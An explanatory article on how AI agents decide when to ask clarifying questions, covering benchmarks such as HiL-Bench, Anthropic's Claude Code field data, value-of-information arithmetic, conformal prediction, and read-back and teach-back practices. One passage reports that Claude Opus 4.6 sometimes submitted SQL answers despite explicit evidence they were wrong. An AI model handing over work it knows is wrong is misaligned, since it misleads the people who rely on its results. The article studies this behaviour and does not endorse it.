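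How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six kinds of gap, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6 percent of runs, while the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5 and 10.7 percent. The effect differed by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 percent of runs in NullClaw and 3 percent in another harness, OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5 percent) than in OpenClaw (19.4 percent). Codex ran in a non-interactive mode with approvals switched off, which may have discouraged questions. A buyer who reads that a model "asks when unsure" would need to know which harness it ran in.

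Success with complete instructions did not reliably predict success with incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full information but the lowest average rates across the six kinds of gap. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped draft the incomplete instructions, and another OpenAI model identified the runs that contained a question. The researchers reviewed both the drafts and the identifications.

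### Gaps that appear during the work

The manager and her agent might agree on everything before it starts, but then the agent opens the folder and finds that half the reports have two dates, a writing date and an approval date. Reading her request more carefully would not have revealed the problem. Elfeki and colleagues built HiL-Bench around gaps like this, which they call blockers.

The benchmark has 300 tasks. In half of them the agent changes the code of a large software project, and in the other half it answers a question by writing an SQL database query. Human annotators put three to five blockers into each task, 1,131 in all. Of these, 42 percent involve missing information, 36 percent ambiguous information and 22 percent contradictory information. For example, one question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

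Every blocker had to be realistic and have one definite answer that the agent could not find or guess. The researchers rejected gaps that an experienced developer would fill with a common default, such as retrying a failed operation three times. They kept a task only if models that could not ask for help passed it at most 5 percent of the time and at least one model came close to 90 percent when given all the answers.

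During the test, the agent can question a simulated colleague. An LLM compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It rejects very broad questions, and it answers a question about two blockers as if it were about only one. A real colleague would be more forgiving. If the agent asked the manager whether anything was odd about the dates in the folder, she would probably explain all of it, but the simulated colleague might reject the question as too vague.

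To test whether agents had to start work before they could find the blockers, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. The model could only read the request and ask questions. It found 11 percent of the blockers, compared with 63 percent when it could explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because they often appear in the request itself. A check that counts only the questions an agent asks before starting work would therefore miss most of the gaps that an agent like this can detect.

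An agent could find more blockers by asking about everything, so the researchers score both the coverage and the relevance of its questions. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions to resolve four of them. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 8 percent. The ordinary average of the two would be 44 percent, but Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5 percent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't make up for asking many useless questions by finding nearly every gap.

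The next table compares models' pass rates when they had all the answers in advance with their pass rates when they had to decide what to ask. A pass means at least one correct solution in three attempts.

| Model | SQL: full information (%) | SQL: own questions (%) | SQL: blockers found (%) | Code: full information (%) | Code: own questions (%) | Code: blockers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
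| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87 | 5 | 15 | 72 | 3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86 | 17 | 23 | 64 | 2 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 34 | 60 | 88 | 7 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 38 | 62 | 69 | 12 | 35.8 |

These models could do most of the tasks once they had the information. The agent's instructions also mention a knowledgeable human and tell it to ask about anything it cannot resolve from its environment, according to the test's public leaderboard, Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

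The models look worse by pass rate than by recall because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If it finds each of four blockers 62 percent of the time, independently, it will find all four in only 0.62⁴, or about 15 percent, of attempts. Over three attempts, its chance of doing so at least once is 38 percent, which is what Claude Opus 4.6 scored on SQL. The same calculation gives Gemini's score of 34 percent. For GPT-5.4-Pro, however, it predicts less than 1 percent, and the model scored 17 percent. That model's good questions may have clustered in a few tasks, or it may have got past some blockers without asking. Still, an agent that finds six in ten well-hidden gaps has some ability to notice them, even if it seldom finds enough to finish a task.

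The code tasks were harder for most models, and none found more than 38.2 percent of the blockers in them. Elfeki and colleagues think this is because models know many common programming conventions. When a specification leaves something out, there is usually a convention that fills the gap, and the model follows it even when the project needs something else. A missing definition is easier to notice when it is specific to one company's database. The published Ask-F1 scores for code are about two to four points lower than the formula gives from the published precision and recall, possibly because of how the researchers averaged over tasks. The pass rates and recall are therefore safer to compare.

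Models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per SQL task, too few to resolve four blockers when each answer covers only one. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that information was missing. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but searched for badges of any kind. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but fewer than half of them targeted a blocker.

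Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that something was wrong and carried on. The researchers used an LLM to classify failures, and it labeled 20 of Claude's failures on SQL tasks as pursuing the wrong objective or making something up. In 8 of the 20, Claude had explicit evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway, even though it could have asked for help. Twenty cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can detect a problem without asking about it, so a tester who counts only questions will underestimate how much the agent has noticed.

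Neither HiL-Bench nor AM-Bench reports how well people do on the same tasks. A programmer given a specification with four well-hidden blockers would probably miss some of them too.

Slightly newer models have improved the HiL-Bench results only a little. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate on Scale AI's leaderboard, at 27.7 percent across both kinds of task, followed by Opus 4.6 at 24.3 percent. The margins of error are around five points, and Scale AI ranks the top four models as joint first. The list does not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI describes Astra as better than earlier models at filling routine gaps from context and at asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Because OpenAI sells the model, an independent run on a test like HiL-Bench would be much better evidence.

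### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts toward behaviour that earns a higher reward. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned a further reward equal to the share of blockers it had asked about, up to 1 for all of them.

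This scheme encourages the model to ask a question even when it is fairly unsure that the question will hit a new blocker. If the probability of a hit is p, the average reward is 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 0.25. The bonus at the end lowers that threshold further.

The researchers trained separate versions of the model on 120 SQL tasks and 120 code tasks, and tested them on 30 others of each kind. Training improved precision, recall and the share of tasks passed. Each version also asked better questions about the kind of task it wasn't trained on, though the gains were smaller than on the kind it was trained on.

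The researchers conclude from this transfer that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. The transfer suggests that the model learned more than the vocabulary of databases. But every task in HiL-Bench contains at least three blockers, so the model never had a task where it should have asked no questions. It could have earned some of the same reward by learning that specifications always leave something out and that asking a few specific questions usually helps. A model that had learned only this would ask needless questions when its instructions were complete. Including tasks with no blockers in the test would help show which of the two the model had learned.

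### Questions in everyday use

Records of real use are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. To protect privacy, Claude classified the sessions and the researchers did not read them.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but its requests for clarification increased faster, and on complex tasks they were more frequent than user interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the numbers.

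Of the times Claude stopped, 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude also stopped to get test results or diagnostic information (21 percent), missing passwords or access (12 percent), and approval before an action (11 percent).

Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user. More experienced users interrupted it in around 9 percent. This probably doesn't mean that Claude misunderstands experienced users more often. They are also more likely to let it act without approving each step, which gives them more occasion to step in later, and they may give it harder work.

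In 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In at least some of these cases, Claude must have lacked information it had not asked for, although the category also includes ordinary mistakes. In another 5 percent, users changed their requirements partway through, so Claude could not have settled those requirements by asking at the start.

Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If staff had just stopped paying attention, interventions would also have fallen, but there would be no reason to expect the success rate to rise.

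### Why benchmarks and field data differ

Agents miss most of the gaps in their instructions in the benchmarks, while in Anthropic's field data Claude asks more questions as the work gets harder. Both can be true of the same agent because the benchmarks and the field data measure different things. Benchmark designers create the gaps themselves, so they can count how many the agent misses. Anthropic could count the questions Claude asked but had no list of the questions it should have asked, so its counts would not include cases where Claude guessed without asking and the user never noticed.

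An agent can therefore ask more often on complex tasks and still miss a larger share of the gaps. As a hypothetical example, suppose a simple task has one important gap on average and a complex task has five. If an agent asks about an average of 0.2 gaps per simple task and 0.4 per complex task, it asks twice as often on complex tasks, but it asks about only 8 percent of their gaps, compared with 20 percent on simple tasks.

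The gaps in HiL-Bench also differ from those in ordinary work. Elfeki and colleagues removed every blocker that an agent could guess or look up, but in ordinary work many gaps have an obvious default or an answer in the project's files. Most users want an agent to fill those in without asking, while an agent that guesses confidently in HiL-Bench scores close to zero. The benchmark measures how agents perform when a guess is almost certain to be wrong, but not how often such gaps occur in real work.

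A wrong guess also tends to do less harm when somebody is watching. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who sees the agent heading for the wrong files can redirect it almost at once. In AM-Bench, an agent could work for up to five minutes with nobody to correct it or answer its questions. Users of Claude Code presumably learn that their answers let the agent continue, and the agent's designers have built the product around these exchanges. The rate of asking in AM-Bench changed so much with the harness that this alone could explain a good part of the difference.

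The studies also cover different agents and tasks. AM-Bench included no Claude models, HiL-Bench ran Claude in a different harness from Claude Code, and Anthropic's sessions were overwhelmingly about software. Nobody has yet shown that an agent doing office work asks more questions as its tasks become more complex.

For a direct comparison, people would have to review a sample of real sessions, with the users' permission, and mark every gap that mattered, including those the agent didn't mention. They would also have to judge which gaps justified interrupting someone. The manager would want the agent to ask about deleting the reports, but probably not about whether to sort the archive by month.

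## Deciding when a question is worth asking

Guessing wrong about whether to delete the reports could destroy something the auditors need, whereas sorting the archive the wrong way would waste a minute of the manager's time. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the expected loss is the loss from a mistake multiplied by the probability of making it. The agent should ask if knowing the answer, rather than acting on its best guess, would reduce the expected loss by more than the loss caused by asking. This reduction is called the value of information.

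### Working out what an answer is worth

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that "clear out" means delete and a 20 percent chance that it means archive. Deleting reports the manager wanted to keep is a loss of 100, in whatever units she likes, because they may be gone for good. Archiving reports she wanted to delete is a loss of 5, because somebody has to delete them later. Asking a question is a loss of 2, because of the interruption and the wait.

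| Guess | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Expected loss if either mistake costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 20% | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Archive | 80% | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The agent's best guess is to archive, with an expected loss of 4. If the manager's answer settles the matter, the expected loss falls to zero. That reduction is greater than the loss from asking, so the agent should ask.

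If nobody is around to answer, the agent should archive the reports even though it thinks the manager probably meant to delete them. An agent that always acted on the most likely reading would delete them, which has five times the expected loss of archiving them.

If the folder has a good backup, so that either mistake means a loss of 5, deleting becomes the best guess, with an expected loss of 1. Asking would avoid that loss but still carries a loss of 2, so the agent should delete the folder without asking. The agent is 80 percent confident in both cases, so a rule such as "ask when less than 75 percent sure" would get one of them wrong.

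Let p be the probability that the manager meant archive. The expected loss is 100p for deleting and 5(1 − p) for archiving. Asking is worthwhile when both are above 2, which happens when p is between 0.02 and 0.6. The agent should therefore ask even if it is 97 percent sure that she meant delete. If either mistake led to a loss of 5, the range would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.6.

The rule also applies to answers that may be wrong. Suppose the manager is busy and gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the agent does what she says, it will sometimes delete reports she wanted to keep (0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2) and sometimes archive reports she wanted to delete (0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4). The expected loss after asking is 2.4, so the answer is worth only 1.6, and the agent does better to archive the reports without asking.

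Whether a question is worth asking depends on the losses as well as the probabilities. An agent that mistakes the live folder for a copy will estimate the loss from a wrong deletion at 5 instead of 100 and delete the reports without asking. A false belief about the environment can therefore stop an agent from asking about its instructions.

### Calibrating on past cases

The percentages above are invented. An LLM does assign probabilities to its possible outputs, but they may not match how often it is right. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) addresses this with a method called KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that checks a model's scores against past cases with known answers.

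In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. An LLM first writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The LLM then picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.

For calibration, the researchers collected 400 scenarios in which they knew the right option and recorded the score the LLM gave it. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. With N calibration cases, the basic method sets the threshold so that the right option reaches it in k of them, where

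k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For 400 cases and a failure rate of 15 percent, k is 341. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

The method works because the new scenario comes from the same source as the old ones, so the score of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most ε. An unrepresentative set of 400 cases could still give a bad threshold, so Ren and colleagues made their threshold slightly stricter, which leaves a 1 percent chance of drawing a set that breaks the guarantee.

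The guarantee covers the share of new scenarios in which the robot, with human help, does the right thing, so it doesn't cover any particular instruction. A robot that handles every common request correctly could meet an 85 percent target while always failing a rare one. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrated on the lowest score that the right option received at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence.

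Ren and colleagues assume that new scenarios come independently from the same distribution as the calibration cases. They also assume that the person answers faithfully, the text given to the LLM describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out the step it chooses. On a real robot in an office kitchen, the plan was right in 87 percent of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76 percent.

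The guarantee does not depend on how good the LLM is. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E over A and B, but it still met the target because its poor scores led to a lower threshold and more questions. It needed help in 86 percent of scenarios, compared with 67 percent for PaLM-2L, the Google model used in most of the experiments.

To measure how much less help KnowNo needs, the researchers compared it with Simple Set, which adds options in order of score until the scores sum to a chosen total. They tuned Simple Set to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo, so that the amounts of help could be compared.

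| Real-robot experiment | Method | Right plan (%) | Task completed (%) | Trials with help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food by preference | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| | Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| | No help | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| | Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| | No help | 62 | 51 | 0 |

Ren and colleagues report that across their experiments, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less help than the baselines. That is a useful improvement over a crude method, but the robot still asked often. In the kitchen, it asked in 67 percent of trials. The LLM's first choice was right without help in 62 percent, so a robot that asked only when that choice was wrong would have asked in about 38 percent.

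KnowNo also doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. If "delete" scores 0.8 and "archive" scores 0.2, a threshold of 0.15 keeps both and the agent asks. A threshold of 0.3 leaves only "delete", and the agent deletes the reports. The threshold depends on how often the agent may fail, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave and putting a toy block on the wrong side of a bowl each count as one failure. The manager could demand a lower failure rate, but then the agent would also ask more often about harmless choices.

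### Choosing which question to ask

An agent missing several details also has to decide which to ask about first. Agents act by calling tools, and *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur et al., 2025) treats each tool call as a form with blanks. A file tool, for example, might need an action and a set of files. An LLM proposes several ways to fill in the form and marks any value that is still unknown.

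Their method treats a filled blank as certain. If a blank is empty and has a fixed list of possible values, each value gets an equal probability, and if the possibilities are endless, the probability is close to zero. The certainty of a whole call is the product over its blanks. The value of a question is then

value = sum over possible answers of (certainty of the best call that fits the answer) − certainty of the best call now

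Suppose the manager's agent has two blanks to fill, "delete or archive" and "last year's reports or replaced ones". This gives four possible calls, each with a certainty of 0.25. A question about the action splits them into two pairs, so its value is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. A question that settles both blanks at once is worth 4 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the agent would rank it higher.

The researchers subtract a penalty from this value for each time the agent has already asked about the same blank. The agent stops asking when the best remaining question scores less than a tenth of the certainty of its best call, or when it has used all the questions it is allowed.

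This is a value-of-information rule with a simplified loss. It counts a correct call as 1 and any incorrect call as 0, so a question about the action and a question about the set of files both score 0.25, even though a mistake about the action could do far more harm. When a blank has two possible values, the rule also always treats them as equally likely, which is crude because the mention of an audit makes "archive" more likely.

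Suri and colleagues tested the method on ClarifyBench, a set of requests about documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and files, with an LLM playing the user. Some requests were complete, some lacked information and some were impossible as stated. To create the incomplete document requests, the researchers took tool calls that had worked, hid up to three of the values and had GPT-4o write requests that left those values out.

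With GPT-4o as the agent, the method got 59.7 percent of the tool calls on incomplete requests right and asked an average of 1.39 questions. The best alternative, which put a description of the tools' parameters in the prompt, got 55.7 percent right with 2.56 questions. A basic agent that could ask questions at any time got 42.9 percent right with 2.68 questions. The method's lead in accuracy over the best alternative is small and scores vary widely, so the evidence is stronger for the drop in questions.

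The agent still averaged 1.08 questions on complete requests, which should have needed none. That was about half as many as the other methods asked, but it is a lot of needless interruption. One reason may be that the penalty applies only to repeated questions, so the agent can ask about each blank once without being penalized.

Other researchers reward questions for reducing uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, this way, which raised its average score on simulated retail and airline tasks from 15.7 to 19.4. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, but the number of bits an answer provides can be a poor guide to its value. If an agent has no idea whether to sort the archive by month or by department, the answer provides one bit, while the answer to "delete or archive?" provides only 0.72 bits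 if the agent puts the odds at 80 to 20. An agent that compared only bits would ask about sorting first, even though a wrong deletion could do more harm.

### Separating an unclear request from a hard task

An agent may be unsure what an instruction means or whether it can carry it out. For example, it may know exactly which report a manager wants but not whether its search will find it. A single confidence score combines both kinds of doubt, although asking the manager would help only with doubt about what the instruction means.

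In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had the agent report two numbers at every step. Action confidence is the agent's estimate of how likely its next action is to make progress. Request uncertainty is its estimate of how incomplete the goal is, from 0 if the goal has exactly one correct interpretation to 1 if critical details are missing. Matsnev prompted the agent to ask for clarification whenever request uncertainty reached 0.5.

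Matsnev compared this with two methods that use a single confidence score, one of which also keeps past scores in the agent's context. The tests used a simulated shop and a text-based household. In about half the tasks, he removed something from the goal, such as a product's colour or the place where an object should go. If the agent asked about one of these, it received the full goal. He ran each method on 100 tasks per benchmark with five models.

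He scored the agents with F1, as in HiL-Bench, but counted tasks instead of questions. Precision is the share of tasks the agent asked about that were incomplete, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks it asked about. With the simpler single-score method, the five models averaged an F1 of 0.39 on the household tasks and 0.18 on the shopping tasks. Splitting the score raised these averages to 0.68 and 0.46.

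These gains are less impressive when compared with an agent that asks every time. When half the tasks are incomplete, that agent has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. This matches the new method's average on the household tasks and is well above its average on the shopping tasks. Accuracy, which also gives credit for staying silent when the goal is complete, averaged 68 percent on the household tasks but only 49 percent on the shopping tasks, which is close to chance. Only GLM-4.7 did well on the shopping tasks, with an accuracy of 72 percent.

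The extra reporting also seems to take effort away from the task. Average success across all of Matsnev's benchmarks and models fell from 28.6 percent with the simpler single-score method to 27.0 percent with the split score. In some failed runs, he found that agents spent much of their reasoning debating whether the goal was complete and little on what to do next. Some individual results changed much more than the average, with DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's success on the household tasks falling from 54 to 22.9 percent.

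In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. They tested this system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects, after removing information from the problem descriptions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, the two agents solved 69.40 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.20 percent for a single agent. The two-agent system also asked fewer questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

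SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems, so the gain is about 41 problems if the researchers used the whole set. This brought the agents' results close to those of agents given full descriptions. Part of the gain might come from having a second agent think about the problem, whatever it was looking for. Still, the result fits Matsnev's finding that looking for gaps and doing the task compete when one agent does both at once.

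### Readings the agent never considers

All these methods depend on the agent giving the right reading some probability. Suppose the manager's agent gives "archive" a probability of only 1 percent. The expected loss from deleting is then 1, which is less than the loss from asking, so the agent deletes the reports. If one in five such requests really means "archive", the average loss from deleting is 20, ten times the loss from asking. If the agent never considers "archive", it expects no loss from deleting and will not ask, however little would be lost by asking.

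There is good evidence that agents' own estimates are too optimistic. When Matsnev compared GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions with its actual success, the average gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, and the confidence was too high on every benchmark. Estimates of request uncertainty have problems too. When he raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household goals that GPT-5.1 noticed fell from 48 percent to 4 percent, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp did best at 0.75. The same number evidently means different things in different models, so a threshold that works for one may not work for another.

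Sampling the model many times may not produce the missing reading. Ren and colleagues tried prompting the LLM 20 times with different examples and using the share of runs that chose each option as its probability. In some scenarios, none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so its estimated probability was zero and lowering the threshold further couldn't include it. By the formula for clean trials, no hits in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent. More samples would help only if the LLM occasionally produces the right reading.

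KnowNo's option E, "an option not listed here", is a partial remedy. It is the right answer when the four options the LLM wrote omit the right step, and the person can then supply that step. If the LLM gives E a low score in such cases often enough during calibration, the threshold falls and the robot asks more. Calibration therefore protects against overlooked readings in proportion to how often they occurred in the past cases, but not against a misreading that first appears when the robot moves to another kitchen.

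The method of Suri and colleagues has a similar weakness at an earlier stage. Its formula uses only the calls that the LLM proposes. If all of them contain "delete", the formula assigns no value to a question about the action, because the proposed calls include no alternative.

A separate detector can also miss necessary questions. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that both simple prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method often do. The paper's own method first searches broadly for possible questions, then decides which are worth asking. With a limit of five questions, it had the highest F1 of the methods tested on four coding agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This comparison comes from the paper that proposes the method, so it needs independent replication. But the order makes sense, because the agent can only score questions it has already thought of.

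Even a question that omits the correct reading of an instruction can reveal it. If the agent asks "Should I delete these permanently or move them to the recycle bin?", the manager can reply "Neither, archive them". That answer is worth far more than the agent could have calculated, because the agent could only account for the readings it knew about. This is a reason to ask slightly more often than the rule recommends when a mistake would be hard to undo.

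### The burden of too many questions

Asking more often also has drawbacks, because each question makes the manager stop what she is doing, work out what the agent means and reply while the agent waits. Poor questions make this worse. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a vague request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked at once whether this meant sorting and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder began with the structure of the items and how to handle their IDs, so the user had to answer two questions before it asked about the sorting order in its third turn.

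Benchmarks can understate how many questions would be needless in daily use, because they contain so many incomplete requests. In Matsnev's household tests, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked about 93 percent of the incomplete goals, and 59 percent of the goals it asked about were incomplete. Since about half the tasks had incomplete goals, it must also have asked about roughly two-thirds of the complete ones. In an office where only 10 requests in 100 had a gap that mattered, an agent with the same rates would ask about 9 of those 10 and about 60 of the other 90. Nearly seven in eight of the requests it asked about would have needed no question.

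Some wasted questions are easy to eliminate. Suri and colleagues' penalty for asking about the same thing twice reduced the number of questions by 18 to 27 percent and changed the results by less than 3 percent. They also used certainty in training, rewarding tool calls more when the agent was certain and questions more when it was uncertain. This raised a small model's accuracy at choosing between asking, acting, answering and declining from 36.5 to 65.2 percent. A larger model trained without the weighting reached only 45.1 percent. By contrast, Qwen3 32B was trained on HiL-Bench with a fixed penalty for each irrelevant question, however unsure the model was.

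An agent that asks many questions can also make its important ones less useful, because people who face a stream of requests may start to answer without reading them, as happens with approval prompts. In the earlier arithmetic, a one-in-ten error rate is enough to make the folder question not worth asking.

The decision rule can account for this by raising the penalty for asking with each question that day. Suppose ten earlier questions have raised it from 2 to 5. The answer about the reports is still worth only 4, so the agent should archive them without asking and mention it in its summary. The manager can still tell the agent to delete them if that's what she wanted.

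## Asking the agent to say back what it understood

An agent that never considers "archive" won't ask the manager whether she meant it. But if the agent restates the task in its own words before starting work, she can catch the mistake and correct it. A restatement can expose a misreading even when the agent is too sure of its interpretation to ask a clarifying question.

### Read-back and teach-back

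Pilots and air traffic controllers use a strict form of restatement called read-back. When a controller tells a pilot to climb to 12,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude and the controller checks that it matches. Marasa (2009) explains that pilots flying under instrument rules must do this for every instruction or clearance. The check fails if the controller doesn't notice a wrong read-back, which is called a hear-back error.

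*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) measured how often each kind of error occurs. It used 47 hours of tape from eight US control centres, containing 3,576 clearances, such as a new heading or radio frequency. Pilots made 27 read-back errors, a rate of less than 1 percent, and controllers missed three of them. Three misses are too few to give a reliable rate, and Cardosi cites another study, of traffic near airports, in which controllers corrected only half the errors. Long clearances, with five or more pieces of information, made up 4 percent of the total but accounted for 26 percent of the errors.

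Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analysed 51 hours of tape from 2006 and found that 4.0 percent of pilots' replies contained a wrong or transposed item and 67.4 percent left something out. They counted each word and digit in a message, whereas Cardosi usually counted a whole radio frequency as one item, so their figures may be higher than Cardosi's more because the scoring was stricter than because the pilots were worse. They recommend that controllers put no more than three topics in one message.

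In aviation, read-back mostly tests whether the pilot heard the instruction correctly. The phrases have agreed meanings, so a pilot who repeats the right altitude almost certainly knows what to do. An AI agent usually receives its manager's words intact, so the manager needs to check how the agent interpreted them.

Teach-back, which doctors and nurses use, is a better model. The clinician explains something, asks the patient to explain it back in their own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again if necessary. Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues studied it in an emergency department because patients often leave with a poor understanding of what staff told them (*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, 2020).

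The systematic review *Teach-back* found benefits in 95 percent of studies, but most measured learning immediately afterwards. The effect on what patients do later is less clear. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* describes a programme for heart bypass patients in which readmissions within 30 days fell from 25.8 to 12.0 percent, but teach-back was only one part of it. In another study, patients who answered correctly in hospital were not significantly less likely to be readmitted. A correct answer is evidence that the patient understood the explanation, but not that they will take their tablets at home.

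Clinicians also use teach-back less than they think. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2019 study in which trainee doctors believed they used it 60 percent of the time but used it only 2.5 percent of the time. After training, they used it 53 percent of the time. Teach-back is easier to enforce with software, because a harness can require a restatement before every task.

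### From a paraphrase to a specification

An agent can restate the manager's request in several ways, some of which reveal far more about its understanding than others. In the examples below, the folder holds 17 reports, 14 of them from last year.

| Form | What the agent might give the manager | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "I will clear out the old reports" | Almost nothing, because both ambiguities remain |
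| Plan | "I will find the old reports, delete them and check that the folder opens" | The agent means to delete, but she can't tell which files |
| Predicted result | "I will delete these 14 files and keep these 3", with their names | The action and the files, for this folder |
| Executable tests | "A report from last November that nobody has replaced goes to the archive", as a check that software can run | How the agent treats particular cases |
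| Formal specification | "A report goes to the archive if and only if it is from last year", in logical notation | The rule for any folder |

A paraphrase can be more specific than the one in the table. For example, "I will move last year's reports to the archive" resolves both ambiguities. But an agent can paraphrase the instruction without choosing between deleting and archiving, whereas it has to choose to predict what will happen to 17 named files.

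If an LLM predicts the list of 14 files from its reading of the request, the program it later runs might select different files. A dry run avoids this because the agent runs the actual program with deletion switched off, and the program prints the files it would have deleted.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a similar range for software, from tests of single cases to complete specifications from which other software can generate the program. In its example, a user asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. One worked example shows which result the user wants, and the user doesn't have to read any code.

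The stronger forms are harder to read, though. The manager can check 17 file names in a minute, but a page of logic might mean nothing to her. The predicted result is probably the best choice for a single folder. Tests and specifications become more useful when the agent writes a program that will run every month on folders nobody has seen yet.

### How TiCoder turns answers into a filter

Users rarely write tests before they ask an AI system for a program. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, therefore built TiCoder, which proposes the tests and asks the user only to judge them. It works as follows:

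1. The user describes the program they want.
2. An LLM writes many candidate programs and a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The user accepts the expected output, rejects it or marks the test as undefined.
5. If the user accepts the test, TiCoder discards the programs that fail it. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards the programs that pass it. An "undefined" answer removes nothing.
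6. TiCoder repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches a limit on questions or runs out of tests. It then gives the user the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the tests they pass, along with the tests the user accepted.

In one example, the user wants a program that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder asks whether the program should accept "aa_bb_cc". The user says no, because they had exactly two sequences in mind, and TiCoder discards every candidate program that accepts the string.

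To choose a test, TiCoder divides the size of the smaller group of programs by the size of the larger:

score = min(programs that pass, programs that fail) / max(programs that pass, programs that fail)

Suppose an LLM has written ten programs for tidying the manager's folder. A test about last November's report splits them five to five and scores 1. A test about a signed original splits them nine to one and scores 0.11. TiCoder would ask about the November report, since either answer removes half the programs. But if the one program that differs on the second test deletes signed originals, the manager would rather answer the question about the signed original first. As with the method of Suri and colleagues, the score is based on the number of readings, not on how much harm each could do.

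The score also ignores programs that crash. In one case, the highest-ranked test was a question about how a program should treat an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The intended program was not meant to handle an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and the question did not help.

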